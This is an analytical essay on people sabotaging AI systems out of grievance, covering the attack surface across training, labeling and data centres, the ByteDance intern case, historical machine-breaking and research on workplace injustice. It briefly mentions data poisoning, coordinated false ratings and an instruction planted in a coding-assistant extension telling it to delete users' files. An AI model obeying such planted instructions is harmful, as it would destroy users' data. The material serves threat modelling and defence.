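# Grievance-driven sabotage of AI systems

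## What counts as grievance-driven sabotage of an AI system?

Grievance-driven sabotage of an AI system is deliberate damage by people who believe that the system, or the organisation behind it, has wronged them. They may be artists who find their pictures in a training set, workers who label data for pay, employees of the developer, or people who live beside its data centres. Their methods include mislabelling data, submitting bad ratings in large numbers, leaking documents and breaking equipment. Security researchers have studied many of the technical methods closely but have given much less attention to who would use them out of anger, and why.

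A case from China illustrates most of the basic ideas. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, alleges that an intern rewrote code to disrupt his own team's model-training jobs between June and July 2024. It dismissed him in August and confirmed this publicly in October (Fortune, 2024). It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million (Mo and Goh, Reuters, 2024), and a Beijing court accepted the suit on November 25, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. ByteDance said in an internal notice, described by Marketing-Interactive, that he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources. There were online rumours of losses in the millions of dollars, involving more than 8,000 graphics processors, the chips that train models, but ByteDance called these "seriously exaggerated". This account of the sabotage and its motive comes from the employer. The intern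 did not immediately answer Reuters' emails, and the reports predate any verdict.

A *grievance* is a belief that someone has wronged you, whether or not the belief is correct, so the intern's complaint counts even if it was baseless. The political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage similarly writes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, that how a person experiences a harm matters more for violence than the harm's objective size. For example, the arsonists who burned British phone masts in 2020 falsely believed that 5G signals spread COVID-19.

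*Sabotage* is deliberate action meant to make a system work worse, cost more or stop. Tampering with training code fits even if the model survives, because wasted computer time adds to the cost. A *threat model* describes what you want to protect, from whom, what that person can reach and do, and what they want. ByteDance's threat model would have to include a junior colleague with a valid account who can edit shared code and who presumably wants either revenge or a bigger share of resources. The *attack surface* is every point at which someone could affect the system, and the shared code was only one of those points. The intern was an *insider*, someone with the authorised access that an *outsider* lacks.

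### How an AI system is built, and who can reach it

Large AI systems go through roughly the same steps, though several organisations may carry them out, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) points out.

In pre-training, a developer copies text and images from a huge range of public websites and trains a model on them, typically by having it predict the next piece of text. Anyone who controls a page that the developer copies, including site owners, artists and people who post on forums, has a little influence over what the model learns. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) might need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data, which is more than any staff could read or check.

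A model at this stage can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant, so the developer pays *data labelers* to write good answers and compare the model's outputs. The developer uses the comparisons to train a second model that scores answers, then adjusts the main model to get higher scores. NIST describes the labelers' material as low in quantity and high in quality, and raw web data as the opposite. One labeler's examples therefore probably influence the model much more than one web page does.

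Engineers, researchers, contractors and interns write the training code and run it on clusters of processors. Some of them can access the data, the code and the model's parameters. Suppliers can also tamper with a system, because developers often build on outside software and on models that others trained.

At release, the developer either publishes the model's parameters or keeps them on its own servers and sells access. Published parameters let anyone alter a copy and share it. If the developer only sells access, most outsiders can do little more than send queries. Other companies build products on the model either way, so a fault in it can turn up in many of them.

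Once a system is in use, some of its users' questions, approvals and ratings may go back into training. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, is an early example. According to *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the research nonprofit MITRE still updates, users of the forum 4chan fed Tay abuse in 2016 until it repeated the abuse to others. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch. Website owners also have a second opportunity to feed the system harmful material at this stage, because many systems look up pages and documents while composing an answer.

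All of this runs in data centers, which staff and contractors can enter. People who live nearby can't, but they share the power grid and vote for the officials who approve the centers.

| Who | What they can reach | Usual grievance | Likely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website owners and artists (outsiders) | Public pages and images that developers copy or look up | Developers used their work without consent or pay | Block copying, sue, or post altered work that misleads a model |
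| Users (outsiders) | Queries, ratings, feedback buttons | An unfair decision, lost privacy, a worse product | Complain, leave, post bad ratings together, or enter false information |
| Data labelers (insiders) | The examples and comparisons that shape a model's answers | Low pay, unexplained rejection of work, distressing material | Quit, organise, or label carelessly or falsely |
| Employees and contractors (insiders) | Code, data, parameters, documents, buildings | Job loss, unfair treatment, fear that the company is doing harm | Object, resign, leak, or tamper |
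| Residents near data centers (outsiders) | The surroundings of the site, and local politics | Higher bills, strained water and power, no say in the decision | Speak at hearings, vote, sue, or occasionally damage equipment |

Artists and residents are both *affected communities*, meaning people who are made worse off by an AI system or supply what it needs, whether or not they use it. The last column runs from mild to severe, and most people probably stop at the mild end. Veilleux-Lepage, writing in CTC Sentinel, cites the monitoring group Data Center Watch, which counted $98 billion in data center projects that stalled or failed between March and June 2025 amid organised local opposition. Hearings, votes and lawsuits presumably account for nearly all of these delays and failures.

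### Where protest ends and sabotage begins

Strikes and boycotts also harm a company, usually on purpose. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) groups a form of strike with a form of sabotage. In a "data strike", people withhold or delete data so that a company has less to train on. In *data poisoning*, they put altered or false examples into the data a model learns from. Both get their power from the company's dependence on data that the public generates.

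That grouping makes sense as an account of power, but it is far too broad for a threat model because it would make an adversary of anyone who deletes an account or installs a tracker blocker. In one survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, 30% of respondents were already stopping or changing their use of some technology to protest against a company, and half were interested in doing so.

It is better to draw the line between withholding and corrupting. A saboteur alters or breaks something that other people continue to rely on. Strikers stop work, boycotters stop buying, and other people refuse to supply their data or labor, but none of them pretends to carry on as normal. Lawful protesters use marches, petitions and hearings. Whistleblowers disclose evidence of wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, and their legal protection depends on where they are and whom they tell.

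Someone who gives an app a false age and location to avoid being profiled is protecting herself. If she does it with a thousand others to make the app's recommendations fail, that is sabotage, though the company receives the same data from her in both cases. The difference is her intent, which the company can't see. Vincent and colleagues discuss Protective Optimization Technologies, a family of tools that help people contest or subvert systems that harm them and that may borrow techniques from data poisoning. These tools are on the boundary between self-protection and sabotage. A company that treats every false entry as an attack will accuse many people who only wanted some privacy.

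A labeler who thinks the pay is unfair could leave the items blank and write down why, or he could click answers at random and collect the money. The developer loses good labels either way, but after an open refusal it knows which labels are missing and whom to talk to. If he secretly answers at random, the developer trains on bad labels, and when it finds out, it has to doubt everything else he did. MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* covers this kind of harm, in which users lose trust in a dataset and waste resources correcting it.

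Sabotage can be done openly, as when someone sets fire to a server hall on camera. But openness is part of what defines a refusal. The distinction between sabotage and refusal doesn't quite match the one between illegal and legal acts. Some strikes are illegal, and an artist may have the right to post a picture altered to disrupt AI training on her own website.

Attacks on people also fall outside the definition, because calling them sabotage would understate them. In April 2026 an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center said that someone had fired 13 rounds into his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The grievance appears in the table, but the target was the councilman and his family.

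### The criminal, the spy, the vandal and the aggrieved

Security planning tends to start from adversaries other than the aggrieved saboteur. A criminal wants money and often needs the system to keep working. In one case recorded by MITRE, two people in China got past the face-recognition check at a Shanghai tax office and fraudulently collected $77 million through a shell company. A spy wants information and hopes that nobody notices. MITRE also records intruders who stayed inside a victim's network for months and used an OpenAI service as a hidden channel for espionage. A vandal enjoys the damage and doesn't much care whose property it is. The 4chan users who went after Tay were probably closest to this type.

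The aggrieved person believes a particular opponent wronged them. The opponent may therefore be able to address the grievance, for example by paying, apologising, changing a rule or reversing a decision, whereas an apology would not dissuade a thief.

It is unclear how often this works. Veilleux-Lepage cites research on anti-nuclear movements which found that governments that talked to their opponents early avoided the worst escalation. He also cites a contested reading of machine-breaking by the Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, in which the violence receded after regulation and welfare arrived. Neither case involves AI, and the governments that chose to talk may have faced calmer movements in the first place.

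Some demands are also much harder to meet than others. Veilleux-Lepage describes a "demonstrative attacker", who wants to expose weak security and force better rules. His model is Greenpeace France, which crashed a drone into a nuclear plant building in 2018. Within days, a parliamentary inquiry had flagged the security failings. Such an attacker has a reason to stop once the rules improve. Someone who believes that AI will end humanity wants development itself to halt, and will not be satisfied by royalties or a complaints process.

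This adversary may also have the public's sympathy. After the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed in December 2024, 41% of American voters aged 18 to 29 said in an Emerson College poll that the killing was at least somewhat acceptable. The case had nothing to do with AI, and the poll is a poor guide to what people think of sabotage such as mislabelling data. But AI is unpopular with young people. In an NBC poll of March 2026, unfavourable views of it among people aged 18 to 34 exceeded favourable ones by 44 points. Colleagues who share a saboteur's complaint may be slow to report him. Veilleux-Lepage warns that a company that responds by treating all its critics as extremists could well make more enemies.

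How to treat such people better depends on their complaint. *Distributive justice* is fairness in who receives the gains and who bears the burdens, and the ByteDance intern's alleged complaint about resources falls under it. *Procedural justice* is fairness in how an organisation makes a decision, explains it and hears appeals. Residents might put up with a data center after a fair hearing but resent it after a secret deal. *Legitimacy* is the belief among affected people that an organisation has the right to act as it does. *Benefit-sharing* means giving affected people part of the gains, through pay, royalties, jobs, lower bills or ownership, though it may do little for someone whose complaint is that nobody asked them first.

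### What the standard taxonomies record about motive

NIST classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. NIST defines goals by the property of the system that the attacker tries to violate, not by the attacker's motive. For generative AI, the four goals are to make the system unavailable, make it perform wrongly, extract private information, or get around the restrictions on its use. A labeler who poisons examples out of anger would therefore fall into the same category as one who does it for a competitor's money.

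This is reasonable for NIST's purpose, since a filter that catches poisoned data works regardless of why someone poisoned it. The scheme also helps describe what aggrieved people can reach. Website owners and labelers have some "training data control", users have "query access", and the intern, if ByteDance is right, had "source code control". The scheme doesn't cover residents, because NIST's subject is attacks that exploit how machine learning works, and it leaves even conventional hacking to other taxonomies.

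NIST calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system. It treats this as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing against the worst case, but some employees have this knowledge as part of their job.

MITRE's catalogue has no set field for motive, although its case-study format leaves more room for it. The set fields cover the type of case, the actor, the target, the reporter and the date. Of the first sixteen case studies, eleven are exercises in which researchers carried out the attack, and several of the real incidents list the actor as "Unknown". In July 2025, someone slipped instructions into an extension for Amazon's coding assistant telling it to delete users' files, and only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. MITRE gives a GitHub username but doesn't explain why the person did it, so it could have been an angry customer, a prankster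 or a campaigner.

MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* comes closest to describing a saboteur's aim. In this technique, attackers wear down confidence in a system until its owner wastes time and money repairing it and doing its work by hand. An aggrieved employee might want that, and so might a business rival. Neither NIST nor MITRE sorts attacks by motive, so nobody can use their categories to count how many began with a grievance. The evidence for that count has to come from court records, news reports, surveys and the history of earlier machines.

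## What do the Luddites and later machine-breakers show?

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke knitting frames, cloth-shearing machines and power looms, mostly in 1811 and 1812. They signed their letters with the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to the story, flattened his stocking frame with a hammer when told to adjust it. The Luddites were selective in what they opposed, though "Luddite" now means anyone who dislikes new technology. Their campaigns are among the best-documented cases of people attacking machines because of a grievance.

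### Three trades and their complaints

The first Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings in the villages around Nottingham. Merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent each week whether or not they had work. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) describes three connected complaints. Piece rates were falling. Speculators had bought frames to rent out, which brought too many people into the trade. Some hosiers were using wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from flat cloth and sewn together. Knitters had used wide frames for years to make other goods without dispute. They objected to this use, which they believed broke a royal charter that also entitled them to destroy the offending frames.

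The Luddites began by disabling machines without damaging them. In early 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from frames that made cut-ups. They left the wires in local churches as "hostages", according to Griffin in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, and promised to return them if the hosiers met their demands. The hosiers refused. On March 11 the knitters demonstrated in Nottingham, and that night a crowd broke 50 or 60 frames in Arnold. Two weeks later the hosiers recommended a return to the old rates, and the attacks mostly died down until autumn.

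Trade then worsened and the agreement collapsed. On November 10 a party attacked a hosier's house in Bulwell, and the defenders shot one attacker dead. The others forced their way in and smashed the furniture and every wide frame, but left the standard frames alone. Later the Luddites also broke standard frames whose owners paid reduced rates, and some that women operated. They chose their targets carefully, but they were partly defending a male trade.

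The croppers of West Yorkshire sheared the surface of woollen cloth by hand and had one of the strongest craft unions outside London. They campaigned for years to keep old laws that restricted finishing machinery. Parliament took evidence in 1803 and 1806, then repealed the laws in 1809. Shearing frames, which would destroy the trade, began to spread, and in February 1812 the croppers started breaking them. One small master in Honley had already dismantled his new frame out of fear. The croppers smashed it but left all his hand shears undamaged.

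In Lancashire and Cheshire, machine-breakers targeted the power loom. The cotton weavers there had also petitioned, and soldiers had shot two of them dead at a mass meeting in Manchester. In April 1812 someone signing himself "General Justice" wrote to Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, giving him seven days to remove his machines. He said his men had held off burning the factory because other, blameless masters rented parts of it. But five days later rioters burned down a mill near Bolton with about 170 steam looms inside, a loss of more than £6,000.

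### Silence, soldiers and the gallows

Luddite parties usually came at night with blackened faces, posted sentries and left quickly. At one early Yorkshire attack the leader called the roll afterwards by number so nobody had to use a name. Many people must still have recognised the attackers, but hardly anyone informed on them. Nottingham's corporation set up a secret committee with £2,000 for rewards, but admitted failure. The town clerk, George Coldham, complained that it was difficult to find a knitter who wasn't "heart and soul" in the business.

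Fear probably helped to keep people quiet. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a notice of December 1811 that threatened informers with death. Spying was also difficult in Yorkshire, because a stranger could pass as a cropper only if he could finish cloth. The army tried and failed to recruit shearmen from the West Country as spies.

In early 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made frame-breaking punishable by death. The maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Coldham had warned the government that the death penalty would backfire, because his informants said they would stop helping if their evidence could hang a man. The Act proved nearly useless for prosecutions, but Randall thinks that it and the additional troops together changed the mood in the East Midlands. He cites an estimate that perhaps 35,000 soldiers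 and militiamen were available against the Luddites by that spring.

Mill owners also defended their own mills. William Cartwright fortified his at Rawfolds in Yorkshire with a breastwork of flagstones and had soldiers sleep there. When a large party attacked with sledgehammers and axes on April 12, he and the soldiers drove them off and fatally wounded two men, neither of them a cropper. Six days later someone shot at Cartwright on the road and missed. Later that month, attackers killed William Horsfall, another owner, who had mounted cannon at his mill. The *Leeds Mercury* reasoned that they had turned on Horsfall himself because his property was too well defended. He had also reportedly boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood, so the fortifications may not have been the only reason. Still, the order of events suggests that fortifying property without addressing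 people's anger may lead them to attack its owners instead.

A special court at York tried 64 people between January 2 and 12, 1813, according to WorldCat's record of the printed *Report of proceedings*. The authorities hanged 17 men and transported others. Scattered frame-breaking continued into 1816. There was mass unemployment that year, and farm workers in eastern England also broke threshing machines and demanded cheaper bread.

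The view Veilleux-Lepage cites, that regulation and welfare calmed the Luddites, doesn't fit the dates very well. Machine-breaking had largely stopped in all three regions by the end of April 1812, when the knitters' bill to regulate their trade was still before Parliament, and the House of Lords rejected the bill in July. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that concessions worked for as long as employers kept them. Attacks fell off after the hosiers' offer of March 1811 and again after new talks that December, and they resumed when many hosiers ignored what others had agreed. Concessions seem to have caused these lulls, though changes in trade could explain some of the pattern.

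### Bargaining or rebellion?

The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) wrote the most influential defence of the machine-breakers, *The machine breakers*. He argues that much of the wrecking was "collective bargaining by riot", a way to press employers over wages before stable unions existed, and implied no hostility to machines. The knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund. If they stopped work, a hungry neighbour might take their place, but nobody could work a broken frame. The threat of wrecking also made employers more hesitant to cut pay, because they risked their equipment as well as a few weeks' profit.

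Sabotage sometimes won workers concessions. In 1726 and 1727 weavers in the west of England broke into masters' houses and cut the cloth in their looms, and the dispute ended in something like a collective contract. Miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable raise. Hobsbawm accepts that other wreckers opposed labor-saving machines, but even they distinguished between machines. In Lancashire between 1778 and 1780, rioters spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

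This reading fits the Nottingham knitters better than the croppers. A knitter could keep using a standard frame at a decent rate of pay. The croppers wanted the shearing frames gone because their trade was about to disappear, and no wage offer would have helped them.

Historians disagree about how political the Luddites were. E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that Parliament was abolishing the laws that had protected working people and imposing a free market against their will, and that Luddism came close to revolution. Malcolm Thomis saw the Luddites as people who broke machines as a calculated policy and had little to do with radical politics. John Dinwiddy later found that trade and politics did mix in the north as the campaign went on, but he found no evidence of this in the East Midlands. Many officials at the time feared an uprising, but Earl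 Fitzwilliam, who was responsible for order in the West Riding, wrote in July 1812 that the country was "not in that alarming state" people supposed. His letter is in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*.

Kevin Binfield collected the Luddites' letters, songs and posters and found that they differed by region. Nottingham writers appealed to custom and the charter, and looked for common ground with the "gentlemen" hosiers. Yorkshire writers were more menacing, and went from threatening employers to threatening magistrates and denouncing the government. Randall links this difference to the fact that the Yorkshire croppers had already lost in Parliament, while the Nottingham knitters still hoped that somebody would listen.

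The letters therefore help show which of these people an employer might have satisfied, though anyone could use the signature. A Gloucestershire clothier received a furious letter from "E. Lud" demanding better wages and cheaper grain. A 15-year-old employee had written it.

The journalist Brian Merchant brought the story to a wide audience in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). He presents the Luddites as opponents of factory owners who used machines to cut wages and get around the rules, a view of their motive close to Hobsbawm's. He also compares those owners with today's technology companies. This comparison is a political argument as well as a historical one, and it fits some kinds of AI better than others.

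Historians also disagree about what the wrecking achieved. Hobsbawm thinks it was at least as effective as any other pressure available to such workers, though it could never have stopped industrial capitalism. Among the Luddites, the knitters won better rates that didn't last. In Yorkshire, most small workshops gave up their shearing frames, but the big mills kept running theirs and undercutting everyone else. In Lancashire, one power-loom factory burned and another firm gave up its looms, but the weavers won no concessions.

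### Counting the Captain Swing riots

Farm workers led the next great wave of machine-breaking. Threshing, which means beating grain loose from its husk, provided up to half of their winter income, and threshing machines took that work away. From August 1830, crowds across southern and eastern England attacked the machines, burned barns and demanded higher wages, often after threatening letters signed "Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents in two years.

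Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the unrest, using data on 9,674 parishes. They located the machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements, since farm sale notices usually listed the equipment, and added machines mentioned in official farming surveys. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one or more.

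That comparison alone can't establish a cause. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or something else about a parish might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on lighter soil than heavy clay. Parishes with more clay therefore had fewer machines, for a reason presumably unrelated to how rebellious their workers were. Before 1830, clay parishes were no more or less riotous than others, and they had similar population densities and shares of farm workers.

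If soil affected riots only through the machines, the researchers could use it to isolate the machines' effect. They estimated that each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots from 1830 to 1832, far more than the average parish's 0.3. A simple regression that doesn't use soil gives about 0.4 riots per machine.

The larger estimate is probably high largely because many machines went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the records included roughly one machine in nine everywhere, 6.5 riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine. This correction is crude, but the lower figure is more believable, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

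The link between machines and riots also varied with local conditions. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing center, where a displaced worker could look for a factory job, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had once kept a cow or a few sheep. The soil method was too weak to use on these smaller groups, so Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive. Their earlier policy brief, *Rage against the machines* (2018), reports that the link was also weaker in parishes with more generous poor relief.

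Machines were only one cause of the riots, since some districts had used them for decades in relative peace. A bad harvest and news of revolution in France also contributed. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the outbreak to a wildfire.

The courts' initial leniency may have encouraged more machine-breaking. Magistrates in Kent could have ordered seven years' transportation for the first convicted machine-breakers, but gave them four days in jail, partly because they feared reprisals. Workers elsewhere took the sentence as a vindication, according to Griffin, and the protests spread. Later courts were much harsher, and the authorities eventually executed 19 people and transported 505.

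Even so, the rioters got much of what they wanted regarding the machines. In many districts, threshing machines did not come back into general use until the start of the 1840s, and farmers who repaired or replaced them risked arson. The 2018 brief also claims that farmers in riot areas avoided other new machines and that inventors took out fewer patents near the violence. It gives no estimates for these effects, and the main text of the 2020 article omits them, so the delay to threshing machines is better supported.

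It is hard to tell how much of that delay the rioters caused. Some farmers had left their machines in the open for the crowd to destroy, and magistrates had advised others to stop using them. Hobsbawm suspects that many employers had never much wanted the machines, which were often a poor investment. The wage increases soon disappeared.

### When unions recommended sabotage

By the end of the nineteenth century some labor activists openly recommended sabotage, mostly in forms less conspicuous than breaking machines. In 1889 dockers in Glasgow lost a strike for higher pay in which employers had replaced them with farm workers. The union told its members to go back and work as slowly and clumsily as the replacements had. The employers soon gave them the raise. People called the tactic "ca'canny", Scots for "go carefully".

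Émile Pouget, a French anarchist and union official, retold this story in his pamphlet *Sabotage* and helped persuade France's main union federation to endorse the method in 1897. His principle was bad work for bad pay. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union founded in 1905, took up the idea. In a 1916 pamphlet, Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, one of its organisers, described sabotage as workers deliberately withdrawing their efficiency.

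That definition covers both an announced slowdown, which is a kind of strike, and secretly spoiled work. Spoiled work can harm people who have no part in the quarrel, as may have happened with the defective Firestone tires made during a labor dispute in the 1990s.

Many unions rejected sabotage. A union that signs an agreement has to be able to promise that its members will do the work properly, and secret damage makes that promise worthless. Sabotage also loses public sympathy and invites prosecution. Idaho made it a crime to advocate sabotage in 1917, and many other states passed similar laws. In 1918 a federal jury in Chicago convicted about a hundred members of the Industrial Workers of the World of conspiring to obstruct the war effort, after prosecutors used the union's own writings on sabotage against it.

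Unions also had less need for sabotage once they could organise effective strikes. Rinaldo Rigola, an Italian union leader whom Hobsbawm quotes, remembered the early working class as "a crowd, not an army", able to fight only through demonstrations, intimidation and violence. From the 1840s, and more widely from the 1890s, British unions stopped trying to keep machines out and instead tried to ensure that their members operated them on union terms. This suggests that organised bargaining can replace sabotage, but unions and wages grew together in those years, so their effects are difficult to separate.

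### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who sabotage AI systems over a grievance would probably choose their targets carefully, as the Luddites did. The Luddites distinguished between employers who owned the same kind of machine, and when some hosiers agreed to pay more, the knitters published the firms' names, which implied that those firms were safe. Someone angry at one AI developer over pay or consent might leave another alone. A company can therefore learn something from which of its products people attack and which competitors they spare.

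The ByteDance intern's alleged complaint about resources and residents' anger at secret data center deals suggest that people with grievances about AI can also lack a way to have them heard. But the history doesn't show that people simply turn to sabotage once their petitions fail. Many workers petitioned in vain and never broke anything, and the Nottingham knitters launched their biggest petition after the frame-breaking, collecting over 10,000 signatures in days.

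Only some groups with grievances against AI are likely to have the local support that the Luddites had. The Luddites' neighbours kept quiet partly because the whole village lived off the trade. Residents around a data center may have similar solidarity, but data labelers who work alone from home in several countries probably don't, and they may not know each other's names.

The most obvious difference between AI and the machines the Luddites broke is that software is easy to copy. A smashed frame could no longer make stockings, but a developer can keep a model's parameters in several places, so a fire at one data center would destroy expensive hardware and leave the model intact. Copying also spreads faults. If someone corrupts the training data and nobody notices, every copy of the model will have the same fault, so this kind of sabotage may have a wider effect than destroying equipment.

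Data labelers are also much more distant from the owners than the knitters were. A knitter knew his hosier, and a threatening letter could bring an offer within weeks, whereas a labeler working through a contractor may not know which company will use her answers. Bargaining by riot works only if the employer notices the damage, knows who did it and why, and can offer something. Secretly mislabeling data doesn't meet these conditions, since the developer may never notice the errors or may blame carelessness. It could satisfy a wish for revenge, but it is unlikely to win a raise.

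Threshing machines stayed out of use for a decade partly because many farmers could manage without them. A leading AI developer will replace broken equipment if it can, because its business depends on it. An ordinary firm that has bought an AI tool of doubtful value is more like those farmers, and might well drop the tool after enough trouble from staff or customers.

The scale and speed of the loss also matter. Threshing machines took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties and created no skilled jobs. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with more recent technologies, which displaced smaller groups more gradually. In a piece for the LSE, they recommend welfare support and alternative work over slowing new technology. These measures could remove much of the reason for anger among workers whom AI has replaced.

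## When does perceived unfairness lead to sabotage?

Most people who feel that an employer has treated them unfairly never damage anything, but economists and psychologists have measured how much more often damage occurs when treatment gets worse. Hardly any of this research concerns AI. It is still better evidence about causes than the Swing riots, because the researchers knew when the bad treatment began and ended and could compare mistreated workers with similar workers who weren't.

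### A pay cut, explained well and badly

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) followed three midwestern US factories that made small mechanical parts and belonged to the same company. After losing two large contracts, the company cut everyone's pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the plants to avoid layoffs. The third plant didn't depend on those contracts and kept its normal pay.

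Executives announced the news differently at the two plants, and Greenberg chose at random which plant got which version. At one, the company president held a meeting of about 90 minutes, showed charts of the firm's cash flow, repeatedly said he was sorry and spent an hour answering questions. At the other, a vice president took about 15 minutes, blamed the lost contracts and offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

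Greenberg measured theft as the percentage of tools and supplies that nobody could account for. Staff from headquarters counted the stock every week without knowing what he expected to find. During the ten-week pay cut, theft averaged 3.7% at the plant with normal pay, 5.7% at the plant with the careful explanation and 8.9% at the plant with the curt one. The three plants did not differ significantly before the cut or after it ended. If the plants were otherwise alike, the careful explanation prevented about three-fifths of the extra theft. At the plant with the curt explanation, 12 of the 52 remaining workers also resigned during the cut, compared with one person at the other two plants combined.

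Choosing at random between two plants can't rule out a hidden difference between them, such as a more relaxed attitude to stealing at one. The explanations also differed in several ways at once, and the president's rank may have mattered as much as his charts. The main difficulty for a study of sabotage is that a thief may simply want the tools. Greenberg couldn't tell whether workers wanted to make up their lost pay or make the company poorer, because asking them would have revealed that he was studying theft.

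Later findings conflict on whether pay or procedure matters more. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that the amount of theft staff reported seeing varied with how fair they thought the procedures were and how deviant they considered stealing. How fair they thought their pay was made no significant difference. But a study of convenience-store chains, described by strategy+business, found that the amount of cash and stock that went missing varied with how pay compared with similar jobs nearby. In Greenberg's plants both seem to have mattered, since the pay cut set off the theft and the explanation limited it.

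### Bad tires and discounted machines

Bad workmanship is harder to detect than theft, but it is closer to what an aggrieved person might do to an AI system. The best evidence on it comes from two long American labor disputes of the 1990s.

In August 2000, Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tires whose treads could suddenly peel off. Many of the tires came from a plant in Decatur, Illinois, where union members had been on strike or working without a contract from April 1994 to December 1996. Firestone had demanded 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, and 30% less pay for new employees. When workers walked out in July 1994, Firestone hired replacements almost immediately.

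Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared Decatur with the two other plants that made most of these tires, neither of which had a comparable dispute. They used 2,597 claims for injury or property damage to estimate how much the claim rate at Decatur changed during the dispute, beyond any change at the other plants. Adjusted for the number and age of the tires, among other things, the rate was 339% higher than expected, or more than four times as high. They estimated that the excess defects killed about 46 people.

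Decatur tires from the dispute years also did worse in Firestone's own laboratory tests, in which engineers ran tires at fixed loads, pressures and temperatures until they burst. Firestone blamed tire failures on the design of Ford's vehicles and the tire pressure Ford recommended, but neither can explain the laboratory results.

It is much less certain that anyone spoiled the tires on purpose. Inexperienced replacement workers, tiring long shifts and pressure from managers for output could also explain the defects. Employees testified that supervisors had told them to pierce blisters in the sidewalls with a pointed tool. But the timing counts against some of these explanations. Complaints were unusually common for tires made in the first half of 1994, when the company was demanding concessions and the regular workforce was still on its old shifts. They were less common for tires made while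 replacements were doing much of the work, and most common for those made around the end of 1995, when returning strikers worked beside the people who had taken their jobs.

So resentment probably affected the work, but it could have done so without sabotage, if people who disliked each other stopped passing on warnings or inspectors stopped caring. Krueger and Mas also caution against applying their result elsewhere. They could study this dispute only because the tires had failed so badly that lawsuits and a congressional inquiry made the company's records public.

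Mas (2007), in *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, avoided part of that problem by studying a firm with no such scandal. The machinery maker Caterpillar and its American union fought over a contract from 1991 to 1998. Mas collected auction records for more than 48,000 used machines and compared American-built and foreign-built Caterpillar machines of the same model and year. Buyers paid about 5% less for the American machines built during the dispute, a loss of roughly $4,000 a machine, or at least $400 million in all.

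The discount appears only when the analysis accounts for the effects of production cuts on particular models. But independent appraisers also gave the dispute-era machines slightly lower ratings, and owners resold them more often. The discount covers nearly the whole dispute, including long periods when the regular workers were working, so inexperienced replacements can't fully explain it.

The union had openly told its members to "work to rule", which meant following orders exactly and showing no initiative. Some may also have secretly spoiled machines, but Mas doesn't claim to know whether they did. He argues that effort falls most where an employer has trouble checking it, which in a complicated product is usually quality. Effort could similarly fall on training data or code that nobody has time to review.

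The poor work failed as a bargaining tactic. The union eventually accepted nearly the same contract that Caterpillar had first offered. Mas estimates that the company saved about $500 million in wages during the dispute, more than the defects could have cost it. At the time, neither side knew how large the hidden damage was, so it could hardly have pushed the company to settle sooner.

### What known saboteurs have in common

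Studies of whole factories can't show what individual saboteurs were thinking, so researchers have turned to accounts of individual acts. Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke (2002), in *Sabotage in the workplace*, found that injustice was the most common cause. People who felt disrespected were more likely to retaliate, while people who felt they had received less than they deserved were more likely to try to correct the imbalance. Sabotage was more severe when several kinds of unfairness occurred together.

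Saboteurs generally targeted whoever had wronged them, and this tendency was stronger when the culprit was an organisation than when it was a person. In *Getting Even for Customer Mistreatment*, Skarlicki, van Jaarsveld and Walker (2008) found a similar pattern in a survey of 358 customer service staff. Staff whom customers treated badly reported more sabotage against customers, even after controlling for how fairly their own organisation treated them.

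*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), by the US Secret Service and CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known study of computer sabotage. It examined 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which current or former staff attacked an organisation's systems or used them to harm a particular person. In one, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer was angry that his role had shrunk. He gathered the firm's production software on one server, got hold of the only backup tapes and left behind a program that deleted everything after the company fired him. The company put the damage at over $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

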